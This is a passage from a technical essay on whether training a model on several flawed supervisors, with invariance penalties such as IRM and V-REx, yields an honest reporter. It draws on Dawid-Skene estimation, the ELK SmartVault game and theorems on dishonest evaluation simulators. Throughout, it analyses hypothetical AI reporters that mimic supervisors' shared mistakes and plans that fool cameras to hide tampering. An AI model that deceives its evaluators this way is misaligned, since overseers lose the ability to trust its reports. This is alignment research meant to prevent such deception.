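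The student's inability to represent *v* accounts for 1 of the remaining loss of 2. The other 1 comes from *z*, which both supervisors add to the truth with the same sign. Because the weights sum to one, every mixture contains all of *z*, so no choice of weights removes this shared error.

Trusted labels do settle the choice of weights, and fairly cheaply. Let *s<sub>w</sub>* be the student trained on the mixture with weights *w*. The difference in loss between two mixtures is

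$$R(w)-R(w')=\|s_w\|^2-\|s_{w'}\|^2-2\,\langle f,\;s_w-s_{w'}\rangle$$

where ‖·‖² is an average square over questions and ⟨·,·⟩ is an average product. Unlabelled questions are enough to compute the first two terms. The third is the average of the truth times a known function, which a random sample of trusted labels can estimate. With *m* supervisors there are at most *m* − 1 independent averages of this kind, however large the student is.

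Li and Cai prove that if *n* trusted labels guide the choice, the expected excess loss is at most *v*₀²*d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of unknown averages (at most *m* − 1) and *v*₀² is an upper limit on the average squared trusted label. For three supervisors and labels of +1 or −1, 200 trusted labels keep the expected excess loss to at most 0.01. Under somewhat stronger conditions, they also prove that no method can improve on the *d*/*n* rate by more than a constant factor.

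There are fewer unknowns if we know how the supervisors were produced. Suppose each one is a weak model fitted to correct answers by a known procedure, using only some features of the questions. Its labels then reveal the part of the truth that those features capture. Together, the supervisors' labels reveal everything except the part that no supervisor's features capture.

These theorems assume squared loss and a student for which training on a mixture of labels is the same as mixing separately trained students. A linear model on fixed features satisfies the second assumption, but ordinary fine-tuning of a language model does so only approximately. The shift argument needs neither assumption. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic.

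### When agreement reveals accuracy

A well-known positive result seems to contradict all this. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers without an answer key. It assumes that the observers' errors are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

For example, three supervisors might answer yes/no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The correct answer is yes half the time, each supervisor errs equally often on both kinds of question, and their errors are independent. Two supervisors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of questions. Supervisors 1 and 3 agree on 0.66, and supervisors 2 and 3 on 0.62.

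To go backwards from the agreements, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be supervisor *i*'s accuracy and *c<sub>i</sub>* = 2*a<sub>i</sub>* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the agreement between supervisors *i* and *j*, independence gives

$$2A_{ij}-1=c_i\,c_j$$

The three agreements give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

$$c_1^2=\frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3}=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

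so *c*₁ = 0.8 and supervisor 1's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which are accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. The method has recovered all three without seeing one correct answer.

It needs one more assumption, because *c*₁ = −0.8 also solves the equation. That solution gives the supervisors accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with every true answer reversed. People usually rule it out by assuming that supervisors do better than chance. Li and Cai find a similar ambiguity in their setting. With at least three supervisors and suitably unrelated errors, the labels determine everything relevant to the choice of weights except one number, which has to come from trusted labels.

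Assuming that the supervisors' errors are independent rules out nearly all the alternative worlds in which the truth is shifted. If we shift the truth by some *h*, every supervisor's error shifts by the same *h*, which usually makes the errors correlated. The conclusion therefore depends on the errors being independent.

Now suppose that the supervisors have a shared belief about each question, that this belief is right 88% of the time, and that their independent slips are departures from the belief. Supervisor 1 reports the shared belief 90% of the time, supervisor 2 does so 80% of the time and supervisor 3 does so 70% of the time. The agreements are still 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, because they depend only on how often each supervisor departs from the belief. The method still reports accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Supervisor 1 is actually right when it reports a correct belief or slips away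 from a wrong one:

$$0.88\times0.9+0.12\times0.1=0.804$$

| | Reported accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 0.9 | 0.804 |
| Supervisor 2 | 0.8 | 0.728 |
| Supervisor 3 | 0.7 | 0.652 |

The method is also overconfident in the answers it infers. When all three supervisors agree, it assigns a 98.8% probability to their being right, but the true probability is 87.1%. With more supervisors of the same kind, its confidence approaches 100% while its accuracy approaches 88%.

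Checking the model's fit would not expose the problem, because the labels have exactly the distribution that Dawid and Skene's model predicts, even though the hidden quantity behind them is the shared belief instead of the truth.

With four or more supervisors, an error that only some of them share can be detected from how often pairs of supervisors agree. Under independence, (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₃₄ − 1) must equal (2*A*₁₃ − 1)(2*A*₂₄ − 1), since both are the product of all four *c*'s. If supervisors 1 and 2 had the same teacher and the others did not, their extra agreement makes the first product larger than the second. A belief common to all four leaves the two products equal.

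### Modelling common confusions

Real annotators do make some of the same mistakes. In *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, Chu, Ma and Wang (2020) examined two crowdsourced datasets, one of photographs and one of music clips. 61.0% of the photograph annotators mislabelled a street as "inside city", and 63.6% of the music annotators mislabelled metal as rock.

Chu and colleagues extended Dawid and Skene's model to allow for errors that annotators share. In the original model, each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the annotator gives each label to items of each true class. Chu and colleagues add a second matrix that all annotators have in common. For each label, a small neural network uses the annotator and the item to estimate the probability that the label came from the common matrix. At the same time, they train a classifier to predict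 the true class.

The classifier's test accuracy on the photographs was 87.1%, compared with 79.8% for training on majority votes and 85.3% for the best rival method tested. On the music clips, the figures were 84.1%, 72.5% and 81.9%, respectively.

The extra assumptions are substantial. Each annotator must decide independently whether to draw on the common matrix. Within each matrix, the probability of a mistake may depend only on the true class. The common and individual matrices must also differ. Chu and colleagues add a term to the training loss to increase this difference, because otherwise it might be impossible to identify which matrix a mistake came from. Without that term, accuracy fell to 85.7% on the photographs and 82.1% on the music clips.

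Under these assumptions, a common confusion is a mistake that annotators tend to make, so on many items someone still gives the right label. The classifier can also learn from other items of the same class. But all three doctors always call the rare cancer in their textbook a cyst, and a model in which it really is a cyst fits their labels at least as well as one in which it is cancer. Adding a matrix for common confusions doesn't remove the shift.

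### What invariance methods guarantee

Invariance methods rely on another assumption, that the process producing the label stays fixed while other things vary. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) works out exactly what this assumption implies when the task is to choose among known input variables.

Suppose that the label is whether a patient has malaria. A bite from an infected mosquito is a cause of the label, and a prescription for malaria tablets is an effect of it. If hospitals differ in their prescribing habits, the relation between tablets and malaria varies from hospital to hospital, while the relation between bites and malaria stays the same. Patel calls a set of variables invariant if the distribution of the label, given those variables, is the same in every environment. The main theorem has three conditions:

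- No environment changes how the label arises from its direct causes.
- The environments differ enough to expose any set that includes an effect of the label.
- They also differ enough to expose any set that leaves out a direct cause.

The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the effects. There are usually several, because adding an irrelevant variable to an invariant set leaves it invariant, but the set of direct causes is the smallest. This holds with unlimited data, but with limited data even testing for invariance is difficult. Two natural tests that should have wrongly rejected an invariant set 5% of the time did so 49% and 100% of the time.

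IRM has the harder task of learning its features from raw inputs such as pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, features that are invariant across the training environments are invariant across all valid environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number of training environments needed grows with the number of input dimensions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues sharpen this for classification. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and *d<sub>e</sub>* others have a relation that varies between environments. With linear features, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the fixed features if and only if the number of environments is greater than *d<sub>e</sub>*. A combination of the varying features has *d<sub>e</sub>* adjustable coefficients, and each environment imposes one equation that the combination must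 satisfy to look invariant. When there are no more equations than coefficients, some combination satisfies them all and also improves the fit to the training labels, so IRM selects it. Three environments can therefore protect against at most two varying features. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to penalties on the variance of the losses, such as V-REx.

Later work needs fewer environments but assumes more structure. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two environments beyond a base one can identify a whole causal graph if the causal mechanisms stay the same in all of them. In *Beyond identifiability* (2026), the number of environments required grows only logarithmically with the number of hidden factors.

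The environments also have to differ in their shortcut features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a separation parameter γ, which is roughly how far the average values of the shortcut features move between environments when the stable features are held fixed. In one of their settings, the number of examples required is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling the separation cuts it to a quarter, and a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

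The practical version of IRM can fail even with enough varied environments. Kamath and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the coloured digits. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, and the colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. In a test environment where the colour disagrees 90% of the time, exact IRM has a loss of 0.18, pooled training has 0.28, and the linear form of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates, has 0.38. Adding any number of training environments in which the colour disagrees less than 28% of the time doesn't change the linear form's solution.

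They also describe a case in which exact IRM selects a poor predictor. Two predictors are invariant across all environments, including those outside the training set. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments and is negative in all the training ones. Since both are invariant, IRM selects the second for its lower training loss, even though it is worse wherever θ is positive.

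### Supervisors as environments

All these guarantees require the labelling rule to be the same in every environment, but when the environments are supervisors, the rule differs between them. Patel's first condition excludes such differences, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that arbitrary changes to the rule would make prediction impossible.

Treating a doctor's label as the truth plus noise helps only if the doctors are equally accurate. Even then, a predictor of their shared belief passes the invariance test along with a predictor of the truth, as in the original 1,000-question example. This is the same situation as Kamath and colleagues' two invariant predictors. Training loss is then the only basis for choosing between the two, and it is lower for the shared belief.

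In their example a new environment could reveal the mistake, but here another supervisor with the same belief would not. A shared error is by definition a relation between question and label that doesn't vary between supervisors, so its separation on Zhou and colleagues' measure, γ, is zero. They show that the stable part of the input can then be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data.

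IRMv1's penalty offers little protection against shared errors for another reason. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that the penalty in each environment is at most a constant times the student's total training loss. The penalty is therefore small for any shortcut that fits the labels well in every training environment, as the shared belief does, whether or not the shortcut would work elsewhere.

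Quirks vary between supervisors, so they are closer to what these theorems cover, but the counting argument is discouraging even for quirks. Rosenfeld and colleagues require more environments than varying features. Each new supervisor adds one environment and at least one new quirk, so the number of environments never exceeds the number of varying features. Their model differs from this setting in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but the 1,000-question example shows the same effect. A student that copies 20 quirks from each supervisor disagrees with every supervisor on 8% of questions, so it passes V-REx's test of equal losses. The ordinary loss rules it out, because the shared-belief simulator disagrees on only 6%.

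It is also unclear whether invariance across three supervisors would carry over to a fourth. Kamath and colleagues prove that when environments belong to a family that varies in a very regular way with some underlying parameter, almost any two of them are enough to find what is invariant across the whole family. If the family varies continuously but without that regularity, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Nothing suggests that supervisors such as doctors or language models form such a regular family.

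### What trusted labels have to cover

Trusted labels can expose a shared error only if they include questions on which the supervisors make that error. If the error affects a fraction *p* of all questions, a random sample of *n* questions will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The same factor appears in Li and Cai's analysis of trusted labels not targeted at particular questions.

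In the 1,000-question example, shared errors affect 12% of the questions, so 20 random trusted labels have about an 8% chance of missing them all. That makes the labels a fairly good test for telling a finished truthful predictor from a finished shared-belief simulator. If a cancer appears in one scan out of a thousand, 500 random biopsies have a 61% chance of missing it. Targeted biopsies would be far more efficient, but somebody has to suspect that the textbook is wrong in order to target them.

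If we train on trusted labels instead of only testing with them, we have to give them a lot of weight. Suppose we add *t* times the student's loss on random trusted questions to its average loss on the three supervisors. The truthful predictor has a total loss of 0.18 whatever *t* is, because it makes no errors on the trusted questions. The shared-belief simulator has a total loss of 0.06 + 0.12*t*. The truthful predictor wins only if *t* is greater than 1, so the trusted labels must count for more than all the supervisors' labels together. A small trusted set mixed in with the rest would count for much less.

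A large enough student can do even better by memorizing the trusted answers and following the shared belief everywhere else. It makes no errors on the trusted questions and disagrees with the supervisors on only slightly more than 6% of questions, so it beats the truthful predictor at any *t*. Holding some trusted labels back from training would reveal the memorization.

Correct labels from a related task may also help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting with correct labels for one task and a biased supervisor's labels for another, where both tasks involve the same hidden concepts in different proportions. Training on the biased labels does not converge to the truth, however many there are, even if the pretrained model is first asked to correct them. Somerstep and colleagues give a procedure that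 uses both kinds of labels and does converge, but it requires knowing the mathematical form of the relation between the tasks, and they describe it as idealized and possibly impractical.

Something like this would be necessary for ELK, where trusted labels can come only from the easy cases.

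## Worst-case arguments about eliciting latent knowledge

Labels from easy cases don't determine what a model will do in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore test training methods theoretically, through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method. The breaker looks for a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter, one that answers a simple question clearly wrong even though the model has the information to answer it correctly. One consistent example is enough to reject the method, even if the situation is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues use this strict standard because a method that works on models of human ability could fail soon after models surpass people, perhaps without clear warning.

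In most of their examples, the predictor and the people who label its forecasts both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's, and the human simulator infers them from the actions and footage alone.

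### Three guards watch the vault

The argument here extends Christiano and colleagues' story to an invariance penalty across labellers, which they don't analyse. Suppose three guards watch the predicted footage for the same 1,000 plans and say whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter is the student, and it can't tell which guard's label it has to predict. Its loss on a guard is again the share of plans on which it and the guard disagree. The table gives each student's losses on guards 1, 2 and 3.

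| Guards' mistakes in training | Direct translator | Simulator of guard 1 | Shared-belief simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 20 quirks each | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 20 quirks each, plus 10 shared errors | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |

If the guards make no mistakes in training, all the students give the same answers, so any penalty computed from answers and labels is the same for each. The result then depends on the *inductive bias* of training, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues explain how this bias could favour the simulator. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people reason, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor. A translator has to connect the predictor's variables to human concepts, so it could need to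 be increasingly complex if the predictor represents the world as molecules, atoms or fields instead of solid objects.

In the next case, each guard has 20 quirks. Christiano and colleagues point out that with a single guard, any predictable mistake favours the simulator. With three guards, copying guard 1 gives an advantage only if guard 1 supplies enough of the labels, and a strong enough variance penalty cancels that advantage, as in the 1,000-question example. So the penalty removes one reason for training to prefer a simulator, but it doesn't separate the translator from the shared-belief simulator. The guards' shared belief is right about every plan in training, so those two are still tied, as they were when the guards made no mistakes.

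This is still useful. Christiano and colleagues expect that a method whose inductive bias favoured the translator on perfect labels would also tolerate a small rate of labelling error. Suppose the bias can offset a training loss of *a*. With one guard who makes all 30 mistakes in the bottom row, training favours the translator only if *a* exceeds 0.03. With three guards whose labels count equally, it does so if *a* exceeds 0.01, since only the shared errors count against the translator. Their report lists other ways to reduce the damage from bad labels, such as training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes and rechecking the few labels that influence the student most. Using several guards belongs on that list. But the penalty does not create the bias, and balancing the guards' labels gives the same benefit without a penalty.

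With shared errors in training and no such bias, the shared-belief simulator beats the translator by 0.01 at every β.

### Agreement and dissent

The ELK report mostly treats humanity as one supervisor. In a note, Christiano and colleagues say their analysis assumes that all people use the same Bayes net. They write that if people understand different things, it would generally be better to have each person label the cases they understand. "Human Bayes net" then means an informal combination of everyone's models. They don't think this changes the basic picture. On this view, three guards are equivalent to one better-informed guard, and the reporter to worry about is one that simulates the combined model.

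The assumption sets aside individual quirks, which are what an invariance penalty acts on. These quirks come up in the report's practical advice, where Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if they were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would collect data from different people who might make different mistakes, along with a small amount of extremely careful data. They would also train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails on new cases has probably been doing something like human simulation, so when reporters disagree, the one to believe is the one that reports tampering where no person would have. They add that this reasoning fails if training rewards any of the reporters for reporting tampering, or merely for differing from the others.

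Other people have proposed selecting for agreement instead. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups them into families and gives counterexamples. One family trains several reporters on different data, or from different random starting points, and keeps those that agree with the rest. This can help only if some are already translators, and the Center thinks that getting even one would be most of the difficulty. If training tends to produce a particular kind of simulator, those simulators will agree with one another, and selecting for agreement will favour them.

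Suppose nine reporters are simulators, one is a translator, and a plan would remove the diamond while fooling every supervisor. Only the translator reports that the diamond is gone. A rule that keeps only the reporters that agree would discard the translator, while a rule that rejects a plan if any reporter raises an alarm would stop this one. An invariance penalty differs from both rules because it compares one student's fit to several labellers. But like the first rule, it selects for agreement, which is a weakness when all the labellers are fooled, because a correct answer then disagrees with every one of them.

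### Stability can be a mark of the simulator

One idea in the ELK report is almost the opposite of an invariance penalty. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter for working with many different predictors, for instance by the logarithm of their number. A translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's net are equal, and this test would give meaningless answers for a predictor that stored its knowledge differently. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way.

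Their counterexample is a simulator that memorizes its own predictor. Before each answer, it spot-checks the predictor and outputs nonsense if the predictor is not the one it memorized. It therefore works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score. Memorizing a predictor normally takes many parameters, which a complexity penalty would penalize. But some enormous predictors have short descriptions. For example, a model of the world as atoms could have a vast number of variables that all obey the same few laws.

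Two prize entrants tried to close this gap by also penalizing reporters that are easy to *modify* to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center responded with a counterexample, a simulator whose code is deliberately scrambled and so hard to understand that adapting it is no easier than learning a new simulator from scratch.

None of this refutes invariance across supervisors, because predictors are not supervisors, but it does show that stability alone is weak evidence of truthfulness. A truthful answer about the diamond should stay the same when a different guard asks, and it should change when somebody swaps the diamond for a fake. The shared-belief simulator gives every guard the same answer, but it keeps giving that answer after the swap.

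Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage is the same, a sensitivity that the simulator lacks. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the stories that a person would find consistent with the footage, so its answers vary as required but have nothing to do with what happened to the diamond.

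### A ladder of better evaluators

Another family of proposals replaces the guards with a sequence of evaluators, each more careful than the one before. *H*(1) is a hurried person, *H*(2) is someone with more time or better tools, and so on up to *H*(*N*), the best evaluator available. If the sequence converges on the truth, a student trained on all of them might continue the trend and end up truthful.

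The Alignment Research Center objects that the student might instead learn to simulate *H*(*M*), an evaluator somewhat better than any in training but still fallible. If simulating *H*(*M*) is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training favours the translator, and the student won't report any tampering that *H*(*M*) would miss.

An invariance penalty makes matters worse here. Suppose *H*(1) is wrong on 100 of 1,000 plans, *H*(2) on 60 of those 100, and *H*(3) on 20 of those 60. An evaluator *H*(4), which supplies no labels, would be wrong on 10 of those 20.

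| Student | Loss on *H*(1) | Loss on *H*(2) | Loss on *H*(3) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of *H*(2) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.0004 |
| Simulator of *H*(3) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0011 |
| Simulator of *H*(4) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0011 |
| Direct translator | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0011 |

The simulator of the mediocre *H*(2) has both the lowest average loss and the lowest variance, so it beats the other three at every β. The proposal relies on later evaluators deserving more trust than earlier ones. V-REx and IRM ignore this order and treat the improvement from one evaluator to the next as unwanted variation.

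A more promising version attaches the number *n* to each label, so that the student knows which evaluator it has to match. Simulating a single evaluator does badly, because the student must reproduce the mistakes of *H*(1) when the tag is 1 and avoid them when the tag is 3. After training, someone asks the student for the answer at a very large *n*. In effect, this deliberately trains a simulator conditioned on the supervisor. The Center expects the simplest such student to model the process that produced the labels, given the tag. That process could never have produced a tag of 1,000, and the student might treat it as a clerical error instead of inferring a nearly perfect evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a recent, related method that uses descriptions of better and worse oversight instead of the prize entrants' number.

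### What the impossibility theorems require

These counterexamples are informal. Friedl and colleagues state the basic worry formally and prove theorems about it. They describe training as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables that also marks an agent's decisions and rewards. In their framework, a training strategy consists of an objective, which may depend only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm. An agent is *robustly capable* over a set of conditions if it acts optimally for a given objective in every one of them.

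During training an evaluator works out its own best answer, and the agent earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. Let *x* be everything the agent observes, *Y* the truth and *E* the evaluator's answer. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some question that can come up in training,

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid x)\;\neq\;\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$$

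The left side is the agent's best guess about what the evaluator will say, and the right side is its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The proof is that reward depends on matching the evaluator, so an optimal agent gives the evaluator's likely answer even where it believes something else. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers don't affect the rest of the environment.

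Unpredictable errors don't cause this harm. If an engineer checking code mislabels a random 10% of it, the most likely label for each piece is still the correct one.

The theorem has one evaluator, but we can apply it to three by letting *E* be the label of a randomly chosen supervisor. If each supervisor gives a third of the labels, a question on which only one of them errs gets a wrong label a third of the time. The most likely label is still correct, so the quirk is not a learnable mistake. If supervisor 1 gives 60% of the labels, its quirks become learnable mistakes, and if the input reveals who is labelling, every supervisor's quirks do. When the supervisors share an error that the student can predict, the label is wrong every time, however we divide up the labels. Balancing the supervisors and hiding their identities can therefore turn quirks into harmless noise, but it doesn't affect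 shared errors. The theorem covers rewards given one answer at a time, whereas a variance penalty depends on many answers at once. The three guards show that adding such a penalty doesn't change the outcome for shared errors.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would err in some condition outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that any of them could be the result for all the developers know, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. Later the agent sees code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict were both optimal in training, but they give different answers on the new code. The theorem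 establishes a risk but not its size, so an honest agent remains possible.

The theorem still applies when training includes an invariance penalty. The penalty is designed to make training favour some students over others, and it does distinguish the translator from a simulator that copies one guard's quirks. But the proof requires only one bad agent that training might produce, and a simulator of what all the evaluators believe is such an agent. If the evaluators' labels are all correct in training, that simulator gives the same answers there as an honest agent and so incurs the same penalty. Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This covers V-REx and IRMv1, which compute their penalties entirely from the student's outputs and the labels.

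To avoid this problem, a method would have to use something besides behaviour, such as the student's size, speed or internal structure, and use it in a way that favours the honest agent. A penalty on complexity favours the simulator whenever translation is more complex than simulation. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because a simulator has to reason through a person's whole model of the world to answer one question, whereas a translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But looking up the answer in the predictor could still be slower if the human model is easy to reason with and the predictor's net has, say, ten trillion variables.

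### Students strong enough to mimic

Weak-to-strong training works partly because real students, unlike the agents in Theorem 5.1, are not perfectly capable. A student can surpass its supervisor if it cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without making further mistakes elsewhere. Similarly, if a textbook is full of misprints, but most are ungrammatical and the reader considers only grammatical sentences, the reader learns roughly what the corrected book would have taught.

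There is a Bayesian argument that this protection weakens as students get stronger. Once a student's hypotheses include an accurate model of the supervisor that captures the supervisor's mistakes, every predictable mistake in the labels is evidence for that model. With enough labels, it becomes more probable than the hypothesis that the labels follow the truth.

It isn't obvious how strong the student has to be to imitate the supervisor, and having all the supervisor's hypotheses plus some more may not be enough. Suppose a weak model thinks a coin lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. If we ask it for one flip at a time, starting afresh each time, its labels look like flips of a fair coin. A student with both of the weak model's hypotheses can't predict those labels properly unless it also has the hypothesis of a fair coin. Emulating an old games console takes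 a much more powerful computer than the console itself, and imitating a weak supervisor may likewise take a much stronger student. The argument implies that mimicry will eventually appear, but only experiments can show when.

Training with several supervisors changes whom the student imitates. If the student can tell who is labelling, in the limit it becomes a supervisor-conditional simulator. If it can't, it does best by predicting how the labels will divide on each question, so its top answer is the majority's. In both limits it reproduces the errors the supervisors share, and an invariance penalty does not discourage those errors.

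One possible remedy is to limit the total influence of the labels. Suppose the student begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth over the shared belief, and each shared error in the labels doubles the odds for the shared belief. Ten such errors make the odds about even, and any more favour mimicry. If later labels count for less and less, so that all of them together can shift the odds by a factor of at most 100, the odds stay at least 10 to 1 in favour of the truth, but the student also learns less from correct labels. Whoever sets the limit must do so without knowing how many shared errors there are. The limit must also cover all the supervisors jointly, because otherwise three people with the same textbook would get three times the influence of one.

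### A second camera

So far the guards have all watched the same footage. The best defense of using several supervisors is that they can have different information. A supervisor who sees something the others don't can avoid an error they would otherwise all make, so the supervisors disagree.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 training plans involve a theft that camera 1 doesn't show. A second camera shows 100 of these thefts, and neither camera shows the other 20. The guards have no quirks. If all three watch only camera 1, they make the same 120 errors, and a student that simulates them has no loss. Now suppose guards 2 and 3 watch both cameras.

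| Student | Loss on guard 1 | Loss on guard 2 | Loss on guard 3 | Average | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of a camera 1 viewer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 88% |
| Simulator of a two-camera viewer | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 98% |
| Direct translator | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.053 | 100% |

The best-fitting student is now right about 98% of the plans, up from 88%, and this improvement needed no trusted labels. The translator also now ranks above the simulator of a camera 1 viewer.

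The invariance penalty doesn't help separate the three students. They all have the same variance, about 0.0022, so only the ordinary loss distinguishes them, and it favors agreeing with two guards over agreeing with one. If only guard 3 could see the second camera, the majority would be wrong about the 100 thefts and the simulator of a camera 1 viewer would fit best. A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy. Above a β of about 3.8, a student that simulates a two-camera viewer can lower its total loss by copying some of guard 1's mistakes, which makes the three guards' losses more equal. As β grows, it copies up to 50 of them, and its accuracy falls to 93%.

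We know which guards have the second camera, so a better way to use it is to believe those guards when the others disagree with them, even if they are in the minority. This resembles the ELK report's advice to let people label the cases they understand. We can also use disagreements to decide when to make an expensive check, such as sending someone into the vault.

Christiano and colleagues consider a stronger version, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer happens to consider flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, and a translator gets it right.

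But another bad reporter survives. It gives the answers of someone with ordinary human knowledge and the patience to check all hundred flaws. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and in those cases the translator also fails, so no training example favours the translator. The two reporters differ when the AI exploits something no person knows about, such as an obscure physical effect that lets a harmless-looking series of memory accesses corrupt the camera's data. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, which would leave fewer such effects to exploit. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a predictor might be a much more efficient way to acquire such knowledge than explaining it to people, in which case the operator would never quite catch up.

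The two-camera guards still misjudge the 20 plans that fool both cameras. With these plans in training, the simulator of a two-camera viewer beats the translator by 0.02 on average at every β. Without them, the two tie, as they did with the guards who made no mistakes. A third camera might expose some of the 20, but any plans that fool all three would cause the same problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers the hope that people could always expose tampering with existing sensors by deploying another sensor or running another experiment, perhaps designed with an AI's help, and describes cases in which this would fail. The next section covers experiments on measurement tampering, which study small versions of the problem.

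The SmartVault can find plans that fool both cameras even if such plans are too rare to appear in the training set, because it searches for plans that look good instead of choosing them at random. Suppose one random plan in a million fools both cameras. A training set of 1,000 random plans will almost certainly contain none, but a search through ten million candidates would come across about ten. A reporter that simulates a two-camera viewer would report that all of them are safe.

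## Training experiments with flawed supervisors

No published experiment appears to have trained a student with an invariance penalty across weak supervisors and then tested whether it imitates their shared errors, so the evidence from training is indirect. Much of it comes from experiments in which the student had only one supervisor.

### How much students copy one supervisor

Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family as both supervisors and students. Each student learned from the labels of a single smaller model. No other labels contradicted that model's mistakes, so they all affected the student as errors shared by every supervisor would.

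The score for each student was the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

$$\text{recovered gap}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%.

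On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing.

We can detect copying from how often the student and supervisor agree. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that answers every question correctly agrees with it on exactly 70%, so higher agreement means the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy, across all tasks and model sizes.

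Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to imitate. This is only weak evidence against the argument that stronger students will eventually mimic their supervisors, because these students trained briefly on limited data, and copying increased with training. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

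An extra loss term rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

This term can correct errors that no other supervisor contradicts, because it draws on what the student learned before it saw the labels. An invariance penalty doesn't use that information. But the method assumes that what the student learned earlier is mostly right. If the student learned the textbook's mistake about the rare cancer during pretraining, the term would only make it more confident that the cancer is a cyst.

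### Errors the student can predict

How much a student copies also depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues tested this with a simplified student, a linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activations on science questions. They compared three kinds of label:

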